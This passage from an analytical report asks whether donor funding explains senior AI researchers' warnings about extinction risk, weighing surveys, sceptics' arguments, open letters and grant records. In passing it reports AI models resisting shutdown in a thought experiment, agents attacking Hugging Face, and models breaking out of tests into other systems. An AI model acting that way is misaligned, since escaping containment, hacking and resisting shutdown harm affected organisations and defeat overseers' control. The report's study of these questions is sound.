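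In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In the London survey two years earlier, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible. The surveys' questions are too different to measure a change in opinion. A researcher might also want to slow down because of jobs or hacking rather than extinction risk.

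As of that July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. It asks the American government to help develop ways to slow down if necessary. Signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. A petition has no response rate, so it can't show what fraction of employees agree. But the signatories' income comes from AI companies, in salaries and shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

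Academics may be more worried about AI than their public silence suggests. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic who attended a FAR.AI meeting that October, reports that his fellow academics disliked speculating about the future because their field had earned a bad name by overpromising before the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed. It adds that some colleagues, when asked, say AI will surely surpass us at every cognitive task soon, and then go on living as before. A survey would count these colleagues as believers in very powerful AI, but they would not be found among the researchers who warn about it publicly.

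### Andrew Ng: how would it happen?

Three senior researchers have argued especially clearly against extinction risk. None is known to have reversed their position by late 2026, though their fullest arguments are several years old.

Andrew Ng founded Google's deep learning team and has taught machine learning to millions online. In a June 2023 letter, *Existential Risk?*, he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He mainly objected that nobody had given him a convincing mechanism. He added that new technologies regularly set off moral panics, such as one about lifts causing brain fever, and that regulators who worry about AI launching nuclear weapons have less time for privacy and competition.

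He also relayed a claim by Chris Manning of Stanford that a "large, quiet majority" builds useful software and doesn't share these fears. The surveys partly support Manning. Most researchers are worried about other things, but the typical researcher does not put the risk at zero.

The *Science* paper that Bengio, Hinton and Yao co-wrote describes the sort of mechanism Ng wanted, though each step is open to doubt. The history of moral panics supports his view less than it seems to, because a list of foolish fears leaves out sensible ones, such as those about leaded petrol. The inventors of the lift also generally didn't fear it, whereas some senior AI researchers do fear AI.

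Ng promised to consult people who disagreed with him, and he talked to Hinton that month. He later said the arguments he had heard were vague and amounted to the claim that it could happen. He is right that nobody can prove a negative, but Hinton and Bengio don't need proof either way to justify precautions against a danger they think is likely enough to matter.

Ng has a lot of money at stake. He runs a fund that starts AI companies, and a business that sells AI courses and publishes the newsletter in which his letter appeared. In 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic. He has accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to get rules that hurt their smaller rivals, and by that standard his own investments are also a reason to discount his view.

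### Yann LeCun: intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Severin Field. His two main arguments concern what machines would want and what they can do.

In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, LeCun argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He said people have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for rank, and machines would lack it unless somebody built it in. Stuart Russell replied that a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off even without such a desire. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

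Engineers give AI agents broad goals, and their safeguards sometimes fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Such failures don't show a desire to dominate, and LeCun could call them bad engineering that people will learn to avoid, as they learnt to build reliable jet engines. The disagreement is about whether people will get enough chances to learn, since an AI that fails, unlike a jet engine on a test stand, might prevent its makers from building a better one.

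LeCun's other argument is that language models are a dead end, because they learn mostly from text and lack a proper model of the physical world. Many researchers had similar doubts. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This argument has held up less well than his point about motives. By November 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* reported that it was very hard to name a task that researchers would confidently call out of AI's reach for long.

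LeCun worked for 12 years at Meta, which stood to gain if he was right. Hinton said that a salary from Google had made him censor himself, and a salary from Meta could have had the same effect on LeCun. LeCun's departure at the end of 2025 is a poor test of whether his salary mattered, because he then founded AMI Labs, which builds an alternative to language models. He now profits if people believe that language models are limited. But his views have been consistent for so long that the company looks more like a result of them than a cause.

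### Melanie Mitchell: no such thing as a clever fool

Melanie Mitchell, who described Hofstadter's terror in her 2019 book, disputes the idea of superintelligence. Writing in the *New York Times* that year about Russell's warnings, she objected to the scenario in which a machine asked to fix the climate does so by getting rid of people. She argued that a machine clever enough to do that would also have the common sense to know that nobody wanted it. In people, intelligence is closely tied to goals, emotions and social life, and she doubts that an engineer could increase intelligence without the others.

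This is a good objection to the crudest versions of the story, and Hinton has partly accepted it, since he now fears a machine that understands what people want and doesn't care. Mitchell would have to show that understanding people's wishes makes a machine share them, and a skilled con man is a fairly clear human counterexample. But Hinton's argument depends on the machine's goals staying fixed while the rest of its mind improves, and nobody has shown that they would.

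In June 2023, Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Mitchell argued that existential-risk scenarios were speculation and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Her second argument is about priorities, and a person could accept it while thinking extinction quite possible.

Her financial interests are the smallest of the three. She works at the Santa Fe Institute, a non-profit research centre, and has no known stake in an AI company, though sceptics can earn money from books, as can people who warn of the danger. As Hofstadter's former student, she also had closer contact with a frightened scientist than almost anyone, and she remained a sceptic.

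## How strong the comparison is

Critics who say that donors created the fear of extinction are making a claim about two groups of people. To check it, one would sort senior researchers by whether safety philanthropy had paid for their own work and by whether they warn about AI, then compare the groups. The best-known scientists would go into the table like this:

| | Known for warning of extinction or displacement | Not known for it |
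|---|---|---|
| Direct funding | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Joelle Pineau, Doina Precup |
| No known direct funding | Geoffrey Hinton (in 2023), Douglas Hofstadter, John Hopfield, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell |

The critics' claim is about the share of researchers in each row who are worried. A few names aren't enough to calculate that share, because nobody has counted everyone else who belongs in each box. The bottom right box alone may hold most of the field.

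### The same five names in two worlds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 senior researchers. A hundred of them have safety grants, and 80 of those 100 worry about extinction. The other 900 could be very different in two imaginary worlds:

| | Funded researchers who worry | Unfunded researchers who worry | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 16 |
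| World B | 80 of 100 (80%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.6 |

World A is roughly what the critics would expect, and World B supports their view much less. But someone looking for five famous, unfunded researchers who warned of extinction risk could find them in either world, since there are 45 candidates in one and 450 in the other.

The five names are more surprising if few people would have counted as eminent. If only 50 unfunded researchers are eminent, and each has a 5% chance of worrying, the chance that at least five worry is about 10%, so finding five would be decent evidence against World A. If 200 are eminent, the chance is about 97%, and finding five is almost no evidence. It is safer to assume the larger pool, because nobody fixed the list of eminent researchers before looking for worried ones, and the standard is loose enough to admit Hopfield based on a signature and a press conference.

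Whether we live in World A or World B can't be settled by surveys, because the answer depends on what counts as worrying. Among researchers who responded, about half gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, which is close to World B's 50%, but about 5% named existential risk as their main worry, which is close to World A's figure.

### Multiplying the cases

The existence of these five researchers is therefore weak evidence, and most of the useful information is in how each of them came to worry. Suppose each scientist's history, including the dates and the reasons he gives, is twice as likely if evidence about AI drives concern as it is if money does. If the five histories are independent, together they are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times as likely. Someone who began with even odds between the two explanations would then favour the first by 32 to 1, a probability of about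 97%.

The factor of two and the independence of the cases are both assumptions, and independence is the weaker one. If one scientist persuaded another, the second case adds little new evidence.

| How the five cases are related | Calculation | Odds in favour of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2⁵ | 32 to 1 |
| One counts in full, and each of the rest adds a factor of 1.2 | 2 × 1.2⁴ | About 4 to 1 |
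| Two are independent, and the rest simply followed them | 2² | 4 to 1 |
| Four simply followed one | 2 | 2 to 1 |

The real cases are somewhere in between. Hofstadter was frightened long before Hinton spoke out, and Hinton's explanation of his own change of mind doesn't draw on Hofstadter, so each might keep the full factor of two. Hopfield signed the pause letter before Hinton's warning, but other people wrote it, which might reduce his factor to 1.5. Yao and Zhang had so much contact with the safety field that 1.2 each seems generous enough. The combined factor is 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.2, or a bit under 9 to 1. A critic who started at 10 to 1 in favour of money would end up near even odds. With the full factor of 32, he would end up at about 3 to 1 against it, so whether he changes his mind depends on whether he assumes the cases are independent.

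These scientists also have more ties to each other now than in early 2023. Hinton and Yao both signed the statements from the Beijing and Venice meetings, according to the participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, so anything either of them has said since 2024 is hard to count as a separate case.

They could also have influenced each other indirectly, through ideas that donors paid to develop. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that MIRI and Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford produced most of the influential early articles. Terms that the two institutes emphasised, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility", are still widely used in AI safety research and policy. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor, who became the company's first investor. Google later bought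 DeepMind, so Hinton spent years at a company that owned a laboratory with these connections. This doesn't show that he learnt anything from them, and his own examples suggest that he read little of the literature. But a scientist without safety funding could pick up an idea at work without meeting a donor. Campos founded SaferAI, which Jaan Tallinn funds, so this is an insider's account of how far the ideas spread. It also reports an outside criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

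Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds after seeing what language models could do, so their cases are not independent. This kind of link does not weaken the argument, because if evidence drives concern, the same evidence should concern both of them. But if they misread what the models could do, they probably misread it in the same way.

### Four open letters

Unpaid contact is easiest to trace through open letters because the signatures are public. Four such letters involve members of the comparison group or their funded peers.

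| Letter | Organiser | Known donors to the organiser | Confirmed signatories without known direct funding at the time | Confirmed funded signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin, Open Philanthropy until 2020 | Hopfield, Zeng Yi | Bengio, Russell |
| Extinction, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | Hinton, Zhang, Zeng | Bengio, Russell |
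| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | As for the pause letter | Hinton, if his gift had not yet begun | Bengio, Russell |
| Containment, October 2026 | A group of academic scientists | None known | None | Hinton, Bengio |

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. Hinton, who still worked for Google when it appeared and thought a pause was impossible, did not sign. The letter covers propaganda and lost jobs as well as minds that might replace us, so people could sign it for different reasons. It also calls for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm caused by AI. These are close to the priorities of Tallinn, who co-founded the institute and also signed. Hopfield's signature therefore put his name to remedies a donor prefers, although he has never proposed most of them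 in his own words.

The extinction statement of May 2023 proposes no remedies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes how the organisation verified signatures by email or personal contact, which makes false names less of a problem than they were for the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety lists the donors Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin as signatories, along with Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and several of his staff. A reader who saw only the length of the list could easily assume that donors, their employees and their grantees were independent of one another.

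SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the superintelligence statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories, as quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". They include five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The press release lists extinction last among possible harms, but the statement doesn't mention it. If the copied grants database is right about the date of the Good Ventures gift, Hinton already had direct funding when he signed, so his signature can't count as an unfunded warning.

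The containment letter came out on 13 October 2026, after AI models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that David Lie, a professor at Hinton's university, told BetaKit "we drafted this letter" after talking to people in AI and computer security. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) has 420 signatories, many of them specialists in computer security. If a model can hack, they want companies to keep it disconnected from the internet at first. They also propose an international body to set standards and record failures.

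The letter never mentions extinction. It says the break-ins could be blamed on badly aligned models or on careless security, and calls for work on both. Someone who thinks extinction absurd could sign it. LeCun did not, though *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) notes that he too regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures. Hinton went further than the letter. On the day it appeared, the *Guardian* published his warning that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance", which Constantin also quotes.

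The containment letter is the best evidence that scientists can organise a warning about AI without a safety donor's backing. But the comparison is weaker because this letter has the least to do with extinction, and its two famous signatories had safety funding by then.

### How organisers sought signatures

In November 2023 The Logic published an investigation into how such letters get their signatures. It opens with Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, who had signed the pause letter because he worried about jobs and about companies taking people's data. That May, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, sent him an email with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Tegmark asked him to sign the Center for AI Safety's statement and wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks".

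Brena declined. He thought the idea of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science, and he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after Covid. He had not known that Open Philanthropy had funded both organisations. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, replied that the institute had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. He said it had contacted people in its network because the statement reflected a goal both organisations shared.

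Asking people to sign a letter is not improper, and Tegmark was open about his aim. The email matters more for judging how many signatories reached their views independently. Hinton had no known safety grant, and the organisers were using his name to recruit others within weeks of his leaving Google. Any scientist who signed because Hinton had signed adds very little to Hinton's own case.

Eminent people could also refuse. Bengio asked Richard Sutton to sign the pause letter. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, flatly refused. He had read books by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark, but told The Logic, "I do not see an argument". Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton, signed both 2023 letters. Two close colleagues with the same expertise gave opposite answers, so an approach from a worried friend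 doesn't determine what a senior scientist will do. But we know about Sutton and Brena only because a reporter found them, since lists of signatories leave out everyone who said no.

A person can also sign a statement without believing what it says. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed the extinction statement and regretted it within days. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* on 1 June 2023 that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, which deserve serious attention but not panic. He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and resolved not to sign group statements again.

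Schneier's mistake is understandable, because most people don't expect pandemics or nuclear war to kill everyone either. No one can know how many other signatories read the sentence as he did. This uncertainty matters little for Hinton, who had already warned of extinction in his own words on 1 May, four weeks before the statement came out. It matters more for Zhang, because his signature is the main evidence that he worried about extinction before the dialogues with Western scientists began. Hofstadter and Yao are not among the prominent signatories of either 2023 letter, so their cases rest on other evidence.

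### Hidden grants

Grant records are incomplete, and the errors mostly run in one direction. A missed payment makes a funded scientist look unfunded, while it is hard to imagine a funder publishing a large grant that it never made. If each of the five scientists had a 10% chance of an undiscovered grant, the chance that all five were really unfunded would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. (The 10% is invented, and seems high for Hofstadter in 2014 or Hopfield in retirement.)

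If Hinton's gift did begin in June 2025, for example, anyone who checked the public announcements that autumn would have put him in the wrong row of the table. One such error would not ruin the comparison, since four cases would remain, but Hinton is the case people cite most.

### Donors who choose the worried

Even perfect records would leave it uncertain whether grants lead researchers to worry about extinction or worried researchers are more likely to get grants. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers already worry, and a donor funds 50 of them. All of the funded researchers would be worried, compared with 250 of the other 950, or 26%, so the grants would seem to have persuaded people even if they had changed nobody's mind.

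Donors do choose people partly for their views, as Open Philanthropy did with Russell. There is now better evidence about Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician whose institute Coefficient Giving agreed to fund 12 days after first speaking to him. His name is on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories, among Toronto colleagues shown with the jobs they held in 2023, so he almost certainly endorsed the concern about extinction years before the grant.

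Money may also influence who enters the field. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told The Logic that plentiful funding from effective altruists was affecting what junior researchers chose to work on. "Academics are always craving funding," he said. Hinton, Hofstadter and Hopfield had secure reputations and little need for grants. If safety money changes people's views, it is more likely to affect those looking for a first job, and a comparison of famous scientists would miss that effect.

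### Other reasons to warn

A scientist without a safety grant may still gain from warning about AI, or from keeping quiet. Company pay could encourage either. Hinton thought his Google salary had made him censor himself, but Amir Hajian of Arteria AI, a smaller firm, told The Logic that talk of doom looked like "a way for Big Tech to build a moat around itself". The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement. Owning shares could also encourage either, because rules that keep out competitors could make a company more valuable, while a long pause would probably make it less valuable.

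Attention is harder to measure than funding because grants databases don't record it. A retired professor who says that AI may kill everyone gets more invitations than one who says it probably won't, so a desire for attention could explain some warnings. This explanation fits some people better than others. Hopfield made a few gloomy remarks at 91, on the day he won a Nobel Prize, and he seems to have had little to gain from them. Hofstadter largely kept his fear out of his published writing for years, which suggests he wasn't seeking publicity. Hinton has had a great deal of attention since May 2023, and a desire for it could help explain why he has kept talking, but not why he changed his mind.

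### A stronger comparison in medicine

Medical researchers have studied the influence of funding much more thoroughly. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with those that had other sponsors.

Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also only 0.83 times as likely to match their results. Sponsored studies were no worse on most standard checks of quality, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, so those checks could not explain the difference.

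Unlike the comparison among AI researchers, the drug-study comparison includes unfavourable studies as well as favourable ones, so every box in the table has a number. Published studies usually name their sponsors, and whether a drug worked is easier to classify than a scientist's state of mind. But the comparison still isn't an experiment, and companies may sponsor trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, much as safety donors fund people who are already worried. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of their evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

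Although manufacturers have an obvious interest in the outcome, their funding is associated with an increase of only about 30%. Suppose safety grants had an effect of the same size, raising the share of researchers who worry from 40% to 51%. A study would need about 330 funded and 330 unfunded researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Five cases are far too few to detect or rule out an effect of that size.

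### A study that could be done

A better study would take some work but no new methods. It could run as follows:

1. Choose the researchers by a rule that has nothing to do with their views, such as the 1,100 most cited people in AI at the end of 2013. Open Philanthropy had not yet begun its AI grants then, and nobody on the list could have become famous by warning about ChatGPT.
2. Search the same sources for everyone, including papers, interviews, talks and signed letters, and record the date of each statement. Send a short questionnaire to people who have said nothing, since silence may hide either fear or indifference.
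3. Remove names, employers and funders from the statements. Have two people who don't know who was funded code each one separately for how likely the speaker thinks extinction is, how it would happen and what should be done. Count a signature separately from a person's own words.
4. Ask donors, universities and the researchers themselves for full grant histories with dates, including unpublished grants and money that came through intermediaries. Record company pay and shares in the same way.
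5. Compare how each person's statements changed after a first grant with how the statements of similar unfunded people changed over the same years. Publish the plan for this analysis before opening the data.

The comparison of changes over time matters most. Suppose the share of people worried about extinction risk rose from 20% in 2014 to 60% in 2024 among those who later received grants, and from 15% to 45% among similar people who never received one. The share in the first group rose by 40 points, but it would probably have risen by 30 without the grants, so the grants might explain about 10.

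The small number of grant recipients would limit the study. Even if 100 of the 1,100 had received safety grants, which is optimistic, the study could reliably detect a gap between the groups of about 15 percentage points, but would often miss an effect as small as the one in medicine. Hiding people's identities from the coders would also be hard, since anyone who has heard Hinton talk about babies and spoons will recognise him. Coders could note whose statements they think they recognise, so that the analysts could check whether the results change without those statements.

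Donors might also pick people who were about to become worried anyway. Funders could best address this by sharing their records of rejected applicants, so that researchers who narrowly won a grant could be compared with those who narrowly missed one. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 offers another test, because some of Sam Bankman-Fried's grantees lost their money for reasons unrelated to their opinions. If funding keeps researchers worried, those grantees should have become quieter about the risk than the grantees of other donors. Most people in both tests would be fairly junior, and if Cho is right, an effect is most likely among junior researchers.

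Critics would distrust such a study if Coefficient Giving funded it, and worried scientists would distrust it if an AI company did. A public research council, like the one that funded the London survey of AI researchers, would be the obvious funder, provided that the donors agreed to share their unpublished records with it.
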